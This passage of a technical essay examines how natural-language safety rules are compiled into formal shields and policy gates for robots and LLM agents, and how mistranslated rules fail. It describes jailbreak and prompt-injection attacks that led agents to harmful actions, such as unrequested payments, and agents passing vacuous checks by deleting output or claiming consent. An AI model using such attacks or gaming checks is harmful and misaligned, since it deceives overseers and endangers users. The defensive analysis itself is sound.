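The eventual-exit rule has another defect that appears when it is monitored. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) introduced the three verdicts described earlier (true, false and inconclusive) and showed how to build a monitor for any LTL formula.

The construction uses two automata, one for φ and one for its negation. A program first marks the dead ends in each, the states from which no infinite continuation is accepted. The monitor then feeds the trace to both. The verdict is false once φ's automaton has only dead ends left, and true once the negation's automaton does. The monitor always gives its verdict as early as possible, but in the worst case its size grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length.

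For the correct crossing rule, the monitor has two states. It outputs "inconclusive" until the robot is on the crossing at red, and "false" from then on. For the eventual-exit rule, both automata always have an accepting continuation. At any point, the robot might still leave the crossing for good, which satisfies the formula, or stand there forever under a red light, which violates it. The smallest correct monitor therefore has a single state and always outputs "inconclusive".

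Bauer and colleagues call the beginning of a trace bad if its verdict is false, good if its verdict is true, and ugly if no further observation could make it good or bad. A formula is monitorable if it has no ugly beginnings. Every safety property is monitorable, and so are some other formulas. For the eventual-exit rule, every beginning is ugly, including the empty one, so the monitor can never return true or false.

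Rules of this shape are common. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for the standard requirement that every request is eventually acknowledged. They compare several definitions of monitorability, with proofs checked by computer, and the choice of definition matters when rules are joined with "and". The weakest definition requires only that a verdict is possible on some trace. The rules GF b ∨ X a and GF b ∨ X ¬a, where GF b means that b happens infinitely often, are each monitorable under this definition, because the first is satisfied if a holds at the second step and the second is satisfied if it doesn't. Joined with "and", they are equivalent to GF b, on which no monitor can reach a verdict. Under the stricter definition of Bauer and colleagues, if each rule in a finite set is monitorable, the combined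 rule is too.

A monitor can reach a different verdict if it has a model of the system. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* define such a monitor, which rules out continuations that the system cannot produce. In the crossing model, a robot that reaches B stays there, so the monitor can then report that the eventual-exit rule is satisfied. It can never report a violation, because a robot on the crossing can always go forward. This monitor is arguably more misleading than one without the model, because a robot can loiter on the crossing through a long red light, move on to B, and still receive the verdict "true".

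A deadline makes the rule monitorable. "If on the crossing at red, be off it at the next moment", or G((on ∧ red) → X ¬on), is a safety property, and a monitor can catch a robot that lingers. But the shield still allows all 13 pairs outside the hazard state, since the robot may walk onto the crossing at red as long as it leaves immediately. Monitorability means that a breach of φ can be detected, so a monitorable formula can still be the wrong one.

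Rules that set no deadline also appear in recent shields. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) shields a simulated four-legged robot that takes instructions from a person or a language model. One example rule is "High speed must eventually be followed by stabilization." In tests with a language model as planner, 480 runs produced 560 safety violations without the shield and none with it. Each run lasted 20 simulated seconds, and no finite run can break the stabilization rule as stated. Unless the count gave stabilization a deadline, the zero is evidence only about the other rules.

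### Formulas that no shield can enforce

Sometimes the loop removes every state, leaving the winning region empty. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) defines a specification as realizable if its winning region is not empty. If the specification is unrealizable, the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does, so no shield exists.

A small error can make a formula impossible to satisfy. In one published example, the environment picks a whole number x at each moment and the system answers with a whole number y. If x is below 10, then y must be greater than 9 at the next moment. If x is 10 or more, y must not exceed x. The system can satisfy both rules forever by always answering 10. Changing "greater than 9" to "greater than 10" produces a formula that looks just as sensible, but the system can no longer guarantee that it will satisfy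 both rules. If the environment picks 9 and then 10, the system needs a y that is both greater than 10 and no greater than 10.

In the crossing example, a translator who drops the words "on the crossing" produces G ¬red. The robot doesn't control the light, which can always turn red eventually, so the winning region is empty and the correct number of allowed actions is zero. What happens next depends on the software. Könighofer and colleagues say the practical solution when no safe action exists is to lower the safety requirements if possible. The tool by Pranger and Könighofer does something similar automatically, allowing the least risky actions when no action in a state meets the risk threshold.

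That fallback makes sense for a drone caught in a gust, where braking may be less dangerous than flying on. But nothing can satisfy G ¬red, and the light turns red with the same probability whatever the robot does. All actions therefore carry equal risk and count as least risky, so the shield allows all 13 pairs, including stepping onto the crossing at red.

Rodríguez and Sánchez mention another option, maximum realizability, which recovers a useful shield when no shield can satisfy the full specification. Any such method has to give up part of the specification. If a mistranslation caused the conflict, the method may drop a correct rule and keep the wrong one, so a builder who gets the message "unrealizable" should reread the formulas before relaxing any of them.

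That message appears only for errors that forbid too much. Any strategy that satisfies the intended rule also satisfies a looser one, so if the correct formula has a shield, every permissive mistranslation of it has one too. Adding the task to the specification exposes more of the strict errors. Suppose the robot starts at A with the light off, and the specification also requires it to reach B eventually. The correct rule passes, because the robot can go forward twice. The off-only rule fails, and so does the red-only rule, because the light might stay off forever. The arrival rule and the eventual-exit rule both pass.

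### What a learner does under each shield

A shield limits what an agent can do, but the agent's behavior within those limits depends on its goals. A reinforcement learner tries to maximize its total reward. Suppose the crossing robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches B, and whenever the light has two possible changes, they are equally likely. The next table gives the average number of steps the best strategy needs to get from A to B under each shield.

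| Shield built from | Light off at start | Amber at start | Red at start | Crossings that pass through the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 2 | 5 | 4 | None |
| Arrival rule | 2 | 5 | 4 | None |
| Off-only rule | Never arrives | Never arrives | Never arrives | No crossings |
| Red-only rule | 4 | 2 | 6 | All |
| Eventual-exit rule | 2 | 2 | 2 | None from off, all from amber, half from red |

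Under the correct rule, a robot that starts at red waits an average of two steps for the light to go off, then takes two steps to cross.

The arrival rule does no harm here, because a robot rewarded for speed gains nothing by waiting on the crossing. If the robot were instead rewarded for sweeping the crossing, with a point for every moment spent there, its best strategy under the same shield would be to enter the crossing and never leave, even when the light is red. Testing a shield with one reward is therefore a poor way to find permissive errors, which may stay hidden until someone gives the robot a different job.

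The eventual-exit rule does not restrict the robot at all. If the three starting lights are equally likely, half of its crossings pass through the hazard. The red-only rule is worse than no shield, because an unshielded robot that starts with the light off crosses safely in two steps, whereas the shielded one has to wait for amber and then walk out into the red.

A penalty in the reward could make up for a permissive formula. If the robot lost more than four steps' worth of reward for each moment on the crossing at red, its best strategy under the eventual-exit rule would be to wait for the light. But Könighofer and colleagues list simpler rewards as an advantage of shielding, since the agent need not learn what the shield already enforces. A builder who drops the penalty for that reason loses its protection against a permissive formula. Under the red-only rule, a penalty doesn't help much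 anyway, because there is no safe way across for the robot to learn.

#### Learning the wrong rule well

Alshiekh and colleagues show that a learning algorithm that converges on the best strategy in an ordinary environment also converges under a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another environment. If φ is wrong, the learner still converges, but on the best strategy the wrong formula allows. Under the red-only rule, that strategy is crossing at red. Könighofer and colleagues add the condition that the shield's restrictions stay fixed over time. If someone corrects the formula halfway through training, the learner is in a new environment and has to adapt to it.

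When a shield replaces an unsafe action, the trainer has to decide how to score the action that the agent wanted. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss punishing the blocked action or giving it the reward that the substitute earned. Neither teaches the agent to be safe without the shield, and they say that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases. If φ is the mistaken red-only rule, punishment would also teach the robot to avoid stepping out when the light is off, which is the only safe time to do it. Punishment can hinder learning even when φ is right. In one of their grid-world tests, the only shielded learner that found the best path offered the shield a ranked list of three actions and received no punishment for blocked ones.

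#### Evidence from experiments

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a learner under a deliberately mistranslated formula and measures the result. The closest work is probably *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, whose repair method recomputes the shield while the agent learns. As noted earlier, though, a mistranslated rule may never trigger a repair. Other experiments address parts of the problem.

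Könighofer and colleagues tested how a shield's strictness affects learning by training a simulated drone to deliver a package past buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind would push it off course. They compared an unshielded learner with three shielded ones, whose shields tolerated a crash risk of 0%, 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps. The learners under the 3% and 5% shields flew between the buildings slightly farther from the walls, learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded one. The zero-risk shield forced the drone to fly all the way around a building, and its final reward was lower. The three shields used the same formula with different risk thresholds, so the experiment is only an analogy to a mistranslation that is too strict. It suggests that a moderately strict shield can help a learner, while a very strict one reduces its reward.

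Other experiments test what an agent retains once the shield is removed. This matters because a builder who discovers a wrong rule may want to switch the shield off. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent controls a snake in a game and tries to cut off a rival. Shielded agents did better during training. When all the agents played without a shield, the agent trained without one avoided violations best, even compared with agents that had lost 100 points for every blocked action. A possible explanation is that the shield steps in well before a collision, so the agent receives the penalty far from the collision it is supposed to learn about.

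*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports more favorable results. In tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and rarely receives a reward, the researchers switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes, either abruptly or by applying it less often over time. The agents kept performing well because the shield had already led them to the reward. When the researchers removed the shield gradually, the agents still committed some violations, but considerably fewer than agents that had never had one.

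The two results are compatible. A shielded learner seems to learn which routes to take more than why to take them. If the routes are good, it may keep using them without the shield, but it has had little experience of what makes the alternatives dangerous. This suggests that the damage from a mistranslated rule could outlast the correction. A robot trained under the red-only rule has learned only one way across, and replacing the formula would block that way without showing the robot a better one. The robot would have to explore again, though it could do so safely once the new formula is right.

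Language models can adapt to a shield without retraining. In the *SafeTap* experiments, a second model explained each correction to the planner in plain English, and repeated unsafe proposals fell by 59%, from an average of 42 to 17 on each type of robot. Rodríguez and Sánchez gave the explaining model the rule from φ that had triggered the correction. If φ were mistranslated, that model would presumably explain the wrong rule just as fluently, and the planner would learn to follow it. The shield would then intervene less often, although the robot would be no safer.

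## Rules that are too permissive and leave the hazard unguarded

A permissive rule, such as the eventual-exit rule at the crossing, can stay in place for a long time because the agent finishes its tasks, the shield rarely intervenes, and the log contains no breaches.

Suppose a company's policy for its AI assistant includes the sentence "Do not send customer records outside the company unless the customer has agreed." A compiler can leave this hazard open in at least five ways:

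| Fault | What happens |
|---|---|
| Missing clause | The compiler produces no rule for the sentence. |
| Too few actions | The rule covers email but not shared links. |
| Dead trigger | The rule applies to files tagged "customer record", and nobody tags files. |
| Check that fails open | When the address directory is down, the gate can't tell whether a recipient is external, so it lets the message go. |
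| Rule reduced to advice | The compiler finds no way to check "has agreed", so it puts the sentence in the assistant's instructions and leaves it out of the gate. |

### Missing clauses and missing cases

Sometimes a clause never becomes a rule, as happened with two clauses of the retail policy that Yu and colleagues compiled. In other cases, the rule covers only part of what the clause covers.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, had OpenAI's o1, now an old model, write rules for household robots, coding agents and self-driving cars. Each rule consists of a triggering event, some conditions and a response, such as stopping the agent. Several of the rules had gaps:

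- The rule for "Avoid misplacing the lighted candle" never checked whether the robot was picking up a lighted candle.
- A rule against putting unheatable things on a stove burner failed to recognize a kettle full of wine.
- A rule against deleting critical files protected only the files and folders that the model had seen in its examples.
- A rule for driving in fog or rain enforced the 30 km/h limit only in the fast lane.

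A list of dangerous things, like the list of critical files, allows whatever its writer forgot, while a list of safe things forbids it. Wang and colleagues' own handwritten rule for pouring liquids lists things that may get wet, such as houseplants. A laptop isn't on the list, so the robot may not pour water on it, even if the rule's writer never thought of laptops.

A rule can also cover the right action but impose too weak a condition. Yu and colleagues tested a travel assistant whose policy allowed a calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants. The compiled rule required only that the user had asked for some change. One user had asked the assistant to send an email, which satisfied the rule, so the gate let through a calendar event that an attacker had ordered. When the same model compiled the same policy another time, it gave the calendar tool a condition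 that would have refused the event, so whether the gap appeared depended on chance.

Their banking gate had a similar weakness. The policy banned changes that the user hadn't asked for, but the gate counted a payment as requested if the recipient already appeared in the account's history. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, planted instructions led to payments to known payees in 11 of 140 runs. In one run, the agent made four payments of $10,000 although the user had only asked a question. Strictly speaking, the fault is in the code that evaluates the proposition "requested by the user", not in the translation.

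#### What AgentSpec's precision and recall mean

The household-robot rules are the ones with the published precision of 95.56% and recall of 70.96%. Let TP be the number of hazards the rules stopped, FP the number of harmless cases they stopped, and FN the number of hazards they missed. The usual definitions are:

*precision = TP / (TP + FP)*

*recall = TP / (TP + FN)*

Recall is lower than precision exactly when false negatives outnumber false positives, so these figures, taken at face value, suggest that most of the errors are permissive.

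Judging by the original paper, the precision and recall labels are probably swapped. Its results table lists 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is recall. The paper then says the second figure could be calculated because the dataset also contains harmless cases, but only precision requires those.

The arithmetic supports the same conclusion. Of 250 hazardous scenarios, 25 served as examples for the model, leaving 225 for the test. Stopping 215 of those 225 gives 95.56%, but no whole number out of 225 gives 70.96%. Since 215 is 70.96% of 303, the rules probably stopped 303 cases, 88 of them harmless.

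If so, the rules missed only 10 hazards, and most of their errors came from being too strict. The paper is inconsistent, because it also attributes the 70.96% to rules that miss some unsafe situations. A builder who relied on the published labels would expect the translator to be too lax, when it might be too strict. For the other two kinds of agent, Wang and colleagues report only the share of hazards the rules stopped, which was 87.26% of the risky code and five of eight traffic violations.

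### Vacuous satisfaction

The idea of a rule that holds for the wrong reason comes from model checking, in which a program checks whether every possible run of a system model satisfies a formula. If a run violates the formula, the program returns that run as a counterexample. If none does, most tools just report success. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, explain that engineers had realized a success may also hide an error in the system or the specification.

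The usual example of vacuous satisfaction is the rule "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment." A system that never makes a request satisfies this rule, even if it cannot acknowledge anything. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the definition that most early work used, which comes from Beer and colleagues. A formula is vacuous in one of its parts, for a given system, if replacing that part with any other formula doesn't change whether the system satisfies the whole formula.

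For a rule of the form G(p → q), one replacement is enough to test this. Put "false" in place of q:

*G(p → false) is equivalent to G ¬p*

If the system satisfies this stronger rule, then p never happens, and the original rule would hold whatever stood in place of q.

A running monitor has only one trace at a time, but the same test works on its log. For example, a translator might turn a robotic forklift's instruction "Drive at walking pace whenever a person is in the aisle" into G(pedestrian → slow), because "pedestrian" is the closest available proposition. If that proposition comes from outdoor driving software and is true only of people on marked footpaths, the forklift could drive fast past workers without violating the formula. The log would also satisfy G ¬pedestrian, so the lack of violations gives no information about how fast the forklift drives near people.

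A correct rule would also be vacuous on a night when the warehouse is empty, so a single vacuous trace doesn't prove the rule is wrong. The rule is defective if its trigger stays false in the situations the sentence is about. Checking this requires evidence from outside the formula, such as camera footage of people in the aisle. A trigger may also stay false because another rule prevents it, for example one that keeps the forklift out of occupied aisles.

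In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe vacuous checks in programs that test whether an AI agent has finished a job. A check is vacuous if it is "satisfied by the absence of the thing it checks". For example, an agent might pass by deleting the file it was supposed to produce. They found 47 such checks in their own catalog, in code that had already passed review and shipped.

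One of the 47 checks was meant to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from the same list of genuine citations that it used for validation, so it recognized a citation only if it came from a series of law reports on the list. Invented cases in any other series passed unchecked. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the checks, none of 209 deliberately ruined outputs got through. But the checks accepted 23.3% of outputs ruined in new ways, which suggests the first result showed mainly that the researchers had fixed the failures they already knew how to produce.

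They also describe checks that rely on a value supplied by the agent being checked. A gate that requires the user's consent gives no protection if the agent can pass it just by claiming that the user consented. Yu and colleagues avoid this by taking facts only from tool results and the user's own messages.

### RoboGuard: a proved shield with a fallible translator

RoboGuard is a shield for robots that take their plans from a language model. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, proved that its enforcement step works, and their experiments show what happens when only the translation gets worse. RoboGuard works as follows:

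1. A designer writes safety rules in English and describes the functions the robot can carry out. In the experiments there were three rules, which told the robot to respect privacy, not to physically harm anyone, and to avoid potentially hazardous areas.
2. As the robot moves, it builds a map of places, objects and the paths between them.
3. A language model applies each rule to the current map and writes LTL formulas about specific actions. If region 2 is a construction site, for example, the formula might be G ¬goto(region_2). This model never receives the user's messages, so a malicious user can't argue with it.
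4. A program joins the formulas with "and", turns the result into an automaton and feeds the proposed plan through it. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot follows the plan. Otherwise, the program substitutes a plan that satisfies the safety formula.

Here the translator also has to work out what "harm" could mean in a particular building. It does this while the robot is running, so an expert has no time to review the formulas.

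The theorem states that the enforcement step always provides a safe plan, "as determined by the safety specifications", whatever the planner proposes. Like the guarantees described earlier, it doesn't cover the translation of constraints into those specifications.

#### How well it worked

The researchers tested RoboGuard mainly in simulation, with GPT-4o as both planner and translator. They wrote 70 requests for harmful behavior, such as blocking an emergency exit or running into a person, and tried each in three environments, for 210 trials per type of attack. Some attacks made the request directly. Others used prompts designed to get around the planner's own safety training, including prompts that a program refined over repeated attempts. In the strongest attacks, the attacker had access to RoboGuard's internal state.

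| Request | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless task | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful, asked directly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful, in a standard misleading template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Harmful, with an automatically refined prompt | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Refined against RoboGuard, seeing only its inputs and outputs | – | 2.5% |
| Refined with access to the map | – | 2.9% |
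| Refined with access to the generated formulas | – | 3.8% |
| Refined with access to both | – | 5.2% |

The attack success rate fell from 92.3% to 2.3%, so about five of 210 attacks still succeeded, compared with about 194 before. On a real wheeled robot, the refined prompts succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. Ravichandran and colleagues say RoboGuard did better on the real robot because they could create harder situations in simulation.

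The paper attributes the remaining failures to missing or inappropriate formulas, because the enforcement step correctly applies whatever formulas it receives. Some of the rules the translator missed involved the order of events. Others depended on a fact about an object, such as that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. A current model would probably recognize this. The paper doesn't report how many failures involved each kind of rule.

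#### Changing only the translator

A further test varied how the translator worked but kept the enforcement step the same. Normally the translator reasons step by step before it writes a formula. The test also included versions in which it wrote the formula immediately or ran at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

| Step-by-step reasoning | Temperature | Attacks that succeeded |
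|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 4.3% |
| Yes | 0.5 | 4.3% |
| No | 0 | 12.8% |
| No | 0.5 | 25.7% |

This test used only the office-building maps, which may explain why the failure rate starts at 4.3%. The rate in the last row is six times that in the first. The theorem holds equally for all four rows, so the whole increase comes from worse formulas. Extra randomness did not measurably increase the failures of a translator that reasoned first, but it doubled those of one that didn't.

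This is the best available evidence on how much a shield's safety depends on its translator, but it doesn't test translation alone. The three rules are so broad that a failure could reflect poor judgment about danger as easily as poor command of LTL, and either one puts people near the robot at risk.

### When information is missing

Like the prohibitions in the airline gate, RoboGuard can fail open, letting an action through because information is missing. In one demonstration, a user tells the robot to find a person and collide with them. The robot's map contains no people at first, so the translator writes no constraint and the robot starts exploring. Once a person appears on the map, the translator writes one and RoboGuard stops the robot from approaching.

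That design is reasonable, because a robot that had to locate everyone before moving would never move. But if the mapping software misses someone, no rule protects that person. Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate map as a limitation.

#### Rules that never fired

Yu and colleagues found a case in which the information was always missing. They tested their gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out ordinary tasks while reading material that contains an attacker's instructions. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote and compiled a one-page policy for each of its four areas of work.

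The compiler could use the condition "the recipient is unknown", which reads an input named "recipient". In three of the four areas, the compiler attached this condition to tools that have no such input. In two of these areas, for instance, the email tool's input is named "recipients". The rules were prohibitions, so they failed open without that input. They looked sensible and loaded without an error, but refused no calls in any run.

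In the area based on the workplace chat program Slack, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded, all through a tool with a dead rule. Yu and colleagues then added a check that compares the inputs a condition reads with those a tool accepts. If they don't match, the compiler substitutes a broader condition that blocks any action whose target the user didn't name.

| Gate for Slack | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
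|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 105 | 90.5% |
| Before the repair | 15 of 105 | 57.1% |
| After the repair | 0 of 105 | 14.3% |

The repair stopped every attack but made the gate so strict that the assistant could complete only one in seven legitimate tasks. A typical task is to summarize an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The user doesn't give the article's address, so the assistant finds it by reading messages, which is also how it finds an attacker's address. The gate can't distinguish the two addresses, so it blocks both.

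The same compiler mistake has the opposite effect in the airline and retail gate described earlier. If a condition there reads an input that the tool doesn't have, the gate blocks the tool permanently. Whether the mistake leaves a tool unguarded or unusable depends only on the gate's default for missing information.

#### Choosing the default

A simple calculation can guide the choice. Let H be the cost of allowing a harmful action, B the cost of refusing a harmless one, and p the share of harmful actions among those that the gate can't check. Refusing costs less on average when

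*pH > (1 − p)B, which means p > B / (B + H)*

If allowing a harmful action is 49 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the gate should block actions it can't check whenever more than 2% of them are harmful. File deletions and money transfers will usually meet that condition, but looking up a flight time probably won't.

Refusing a tool call is usually safe, though it can be annoying, but refusing may not be safe for a vehicle. One rule that o1 wrote for Wang and colleagues makes the car stop suddenly whenever it detects an obstacle within five meters, which could itself cause a collision. A builder of physical systems has to specify what "refuse" means before deciding that a check should fail closed.

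The calculation also assumes that information is missing only occasionally. When a rule reads an input that doesn't exist, the default applies to every call, so the rule either allows everything if it fails open or blocks everything if it fails closed, and neither is what the original sentence meant. A compiler can detect this mismatch in advance by comparing names, and it should report the problem to a person rather than rely on the default.

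### Rules that become advice

The fifth fault from the opening table occurs in a car assistant. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a system that checks the assistant's planned actions and replies against the manufacturer's written policy. A language model compiles the policy into rules and then tries to make some of them executable.

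One sentence in the policy requires the assistant to close all windows that are open more than 20% when it turns on the air conditioning. The executable version has five parts: a tool that reads the window positions, a pattern that extracts each window's position, the comparison "greater than", the threshold 20, and the command to close a window. If the four windows are open 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, the program sends the assistant the exact commands to close the first two.

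To produce such a command, the compiler has to fill in inputs that the tool accepts. If it can't validate them, it discards the executable version, and a rule that the manufacturer wrote as a requirement becomes advisory. The assistant has to revise its plan after a definite finding from the program, but a second language model can discard an advisory finding.

Bouchekir and colleagues designed it this way so that a bad rule could never force the car to carry out an invalid command. They applied the same principle elsewhere in the system:

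- If a check crashes, the system ignores it, so a defective check can't block a good plan.
- If a finding demands a set of actions that the assistant has already revised away, the system drops it, so two checks can't send a plan back and forth forever.
- If definite findings remain after a fixed number of revisions, the assistant gets one last attempt. In the published algorithm, the result then goes out without another check.

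Each of these choices keeps the assistant responsive, but each fails open. A driver waiting for the air conditioning would probably agree with these priorities, but they would be dangerous in a system whose rules protect people from injury.

The system completed 53.3% of 30 hidden benchmark tasks in all three attempts, one task more than the baseline's 50.0%. Bouchekir and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to the language model's varying plans, and note that the checks do nothing when no compiled rule covers a task. They don't report how many rules were downgraded to advice, so we can't tell from the results how much protection was lost. A builder who uses such a compiler should have it list every downgraded rule, because these rules won't appear in the enforcement log.

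### How permissive errors show in service

Bhardwaj and colleagues observe that when a check wrongly accepts something, the system reports success and raises no error. The remaining clues are rules that never fire and harm that occurs without an alarm.

A rule that has never triggered becomes suspicious once enough runs have passed that its trigger should have occurred. If the trigger should occur in a fraction r of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of never seeing it in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a trigger expected in one run out of 100, this chance is about 5% after 300 runs and below 1% after 500. A rule about people in the aisle that has never triggered in 500 shifts at a busy warehouse is almost certainly broken, but the same record for a rule about fires is no evidence of a fault, because fires are rare.

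The log has to record how often each rule's trigger became true as well as how often the shield stepped in. If a trigger is often true but its rule never blocks anything, the agent may simply be behaving well. If the trigger never becomes true, someone should check how the system computes it.

Overall totals can hide a rule that never fires. The unrepaired Slack gate refused many calls and cut successful attacks from 74 to 15, so anyone looking only at the totals would have concluded that it worked. The gap appears only in separate counts for each combination of rule and tool.

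In AgentDojo's office area, which covers email, calendars and files, five of the unrepaired gate's six combinations were dead. The assistant completed 87.5% of its legitimate tasks, the same share as with no gate. The gate would have seemed ideal to its users because it never interfered with their work. But attacks succeeded in 7.7% of runs with the gate and 7.3% without it. Yu and colleagues could see this only because they staged the attacks themselves. In a real office, the failure might have gone unnoticed until a file went missing.

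## Rules that are too strict and block intended behaviour

When a rule is too strict, users usually notice quickly because the agent stops doing something they asked for. Builders therefore tend to consider this less serious than a rule that is too loose, and for many tool calls they are right. But an overly strict rule can also block a safety measure or push the agent into doing something worse.

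### Four faulty rules from one compiler

Yu and colleagues describe four rules from their compiler, NOMOS, that block too much in different ways:

| Policy sentence | Compiled rule | Effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the user at the start, by email or by name and zip code (retail) | Block every tool until authentication | No conversation can proceed | Strict |
| Get the user's confirmation before updating the booking database (airline) | Block until confirmation, on a list of tools that includes eight read-only ones | The agent needs permission to look up a flight | Strict |
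| Check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request (telecom) | Block payment requests while a bill is overdue | The gate refuses proper requests and allows improper ones | Mixed |
| Basic economy flights cannot be modified (airline) | Block the tool that updates a reservation's flights if the cabin is basic economy | The gate refuses cabin upgrades that the policy permits | Strict |

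The rule required the agent to authenticate a customer before using any of the retailer's tools, including the two that find a customer by email address or by name and zip code. The agent needs those two tools to authenticate people, so it could never authenticate anyone. In LTL, the rule is ¬call W authenticated, where "call" is true whenever the agent uses a tool. Because "authenticated" becomes true only after a lookup has returned a result, the formula amounts to G ¬call. The formula is too strict, not too loose, since an agent that never uses a tool never acts for someone it hasn't authenticated. Checking whether a shield exists for the formula wouldn't expose the problem, because the agent can always comply by never using a tool.

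A larger commercial model made a similar mistake with the airline policy. It wrote an authentication rule for all 14 airline tools, although none of them can authenticate anyone, so the gate would have refused every call. Two rules that are harmless alone can also deadlock if each blocks the tool needed to satisfy the other.

The confirmation rule comes from a sentence about actions that change the booking database. The compiled version also covered eight tools that only look things up or do calculations, so the agent would have had to ask for confirmation before checking a flight's status. The compiler's structural checks repaired this rule and the authentication rule before any agent ran under them.

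The payment rule passed those checks. Yu and colleagues found the fault by replaying the rule over recorded conversations, where it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The rule is reversed rather than just too strict, because it also allows a request to a customer whose bill isn't overdue. Prohibitions in this gate fail open, so an agent that never looked at the bill could probably send its request, while one that looked and found the bill overdue could not. The same condition worked properly on the tool that resumes a customer's phone line, where it blocked none of 44 calls.

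The basic economy rule is the only one of the four that ran in the finished gate. Another clause of the airline's policy lets customers change cabin, even from basic economy, if they keep their flights. The agent uses the same tool to change cabins and flights, and the rule covers the whole tool, so it also blocks these permitted cabin changes. The formula given earlier for the basic economy sentence, G(basic → ¬modify), has the same fault unless "modify" means only changing flights. Yu and colleagues repeated the mistake in the reference rules they wrote by hand to measure violations.

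### When refusing is safe and when it isn't

There are good reasons to prefer errors that make a rule too strict. Such a rule still guards against the hazard described in the original sentence, and a wrongful refusal is usually easy to reverse. If a shield wrongly refuses to cancel a booking, somebody can cancel it an hour later, but if it wrongly allows a cancellation, the seat may be gone.

In one of the airline conversations, a refusal went fairly well. A customer confirmed a booking, the first attempt failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again without asking. The gate blocked the second attempt because each confirmation covers only one. The agent apologized and passed the customer to a human, with a summary that named the rule responsible. It is debatable whether the customer's "yes" should have covered the second attempt, but nothing irreversible happened and the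 human knew which rule to look at.

However, the guarantee covers only the hazard the sentence is about, and blocking an action can expose people to a different hazard. At the crossing, a ban on moving at amber would strand a robot already halfway across when the light changed. The authentication rule blocked an identity check, which is itself a safety measure.

An agent may also try a different action after a refusal. In one of Yu and colleagues' simulated attacks on an office assistant, the user asked the assistant to delete file 11. The gate blocked the deletion, and the assistant deleted file 1 instead. The gate allowed this because the user's request contained a 1, as the number of an item in a list. The wrong deletion also required a second fault, in the code that matches names, but it began when the gate blocked exactly what the user wanted.

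#### Lufthansa flight 2904

Blocking a command is most dangerous when there is no time to undo the block. On September 14, 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. One of the two pilots and one of the 64 passengers died.

Two of the aircraft's braking devices are meant for use only on the ground. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forward. Both would be dangerous in the air, so the aircraft kept them locked until it detected a landing. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions that stood for "on the ground":

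- **Spoilers:** (load_left ∧ load_right) ∨ (spin_left ∧ spin_right), where ∨ means "or"
- **Reversers:** load_left ∧ load_right

Here "load" means that a main landing-gear leg carries at least 6,300 kg, enough to compress its shock absorber. "Spin" means that the wheels on that leg are turning faster than 72 knots.

The crew had heard warnings of sudden wind changes and were flying about 20 knots faster than usual. They banked the aircraft to the right against a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first. The wings were still producing so much lift that the left landing gear didn't register a landing for another nine seconds.

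| Seconds after first contact | Meters along the 2,800-meter runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | Right main wheels touch |
| 4 | 1,113 | Crew select full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 | Left leg registers the landing, unlocking both devices |
| 11 | 1,680 | Spoilers fully raised |
| 14 | 1,900 | Reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

The wheel brakes had a separate wheel-speed condition and began to work about four seconds after the left landing gear registered touchdown. The pilot had tried the brakes right after the first contact and asked his colleague to help when nothing happened.

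Both conditions are too strict as translations of "on the ground". The fault lay in the choice of proposition, because an aircraft can be on the runway with too little weight on one leg. Like the authentication rule, the conditions also blocked an action that would have helped meet them. Raising the spoilers would have pressed the wheels down, but the spoilers could not rise until the wheels were already pressed down or both sets were spinning fast. The investigators thought the tires were probably sliding on water from the start, which may be why the wheel-speed alternative didn't help.

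A rough calculation suggests that the delay mattered. An aircraft braking steadily from speed v at deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a, and the average deceleration in Warsaw was about 2.1 m/s². Braking from the first contact, at 87.5 m/s, would have taken about 1,820 meters and ended about 210 meters before the end of the runway. Braking from the moment the left leg registered, at 79.2 m/s, takes about 1,490 meters and ends about 220 meters past the end of the runway. The formula is a little optimistic, since the investigators put the real shortfall at about 310 meters and lightly loaded wheels grip poorly.

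The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions rather than to the rule. They landed too fast and too far along the runway, with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, when they could still have climbed away and tried again. The commission also noted that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the brakes and that they had no way to override the lock. It recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency override.

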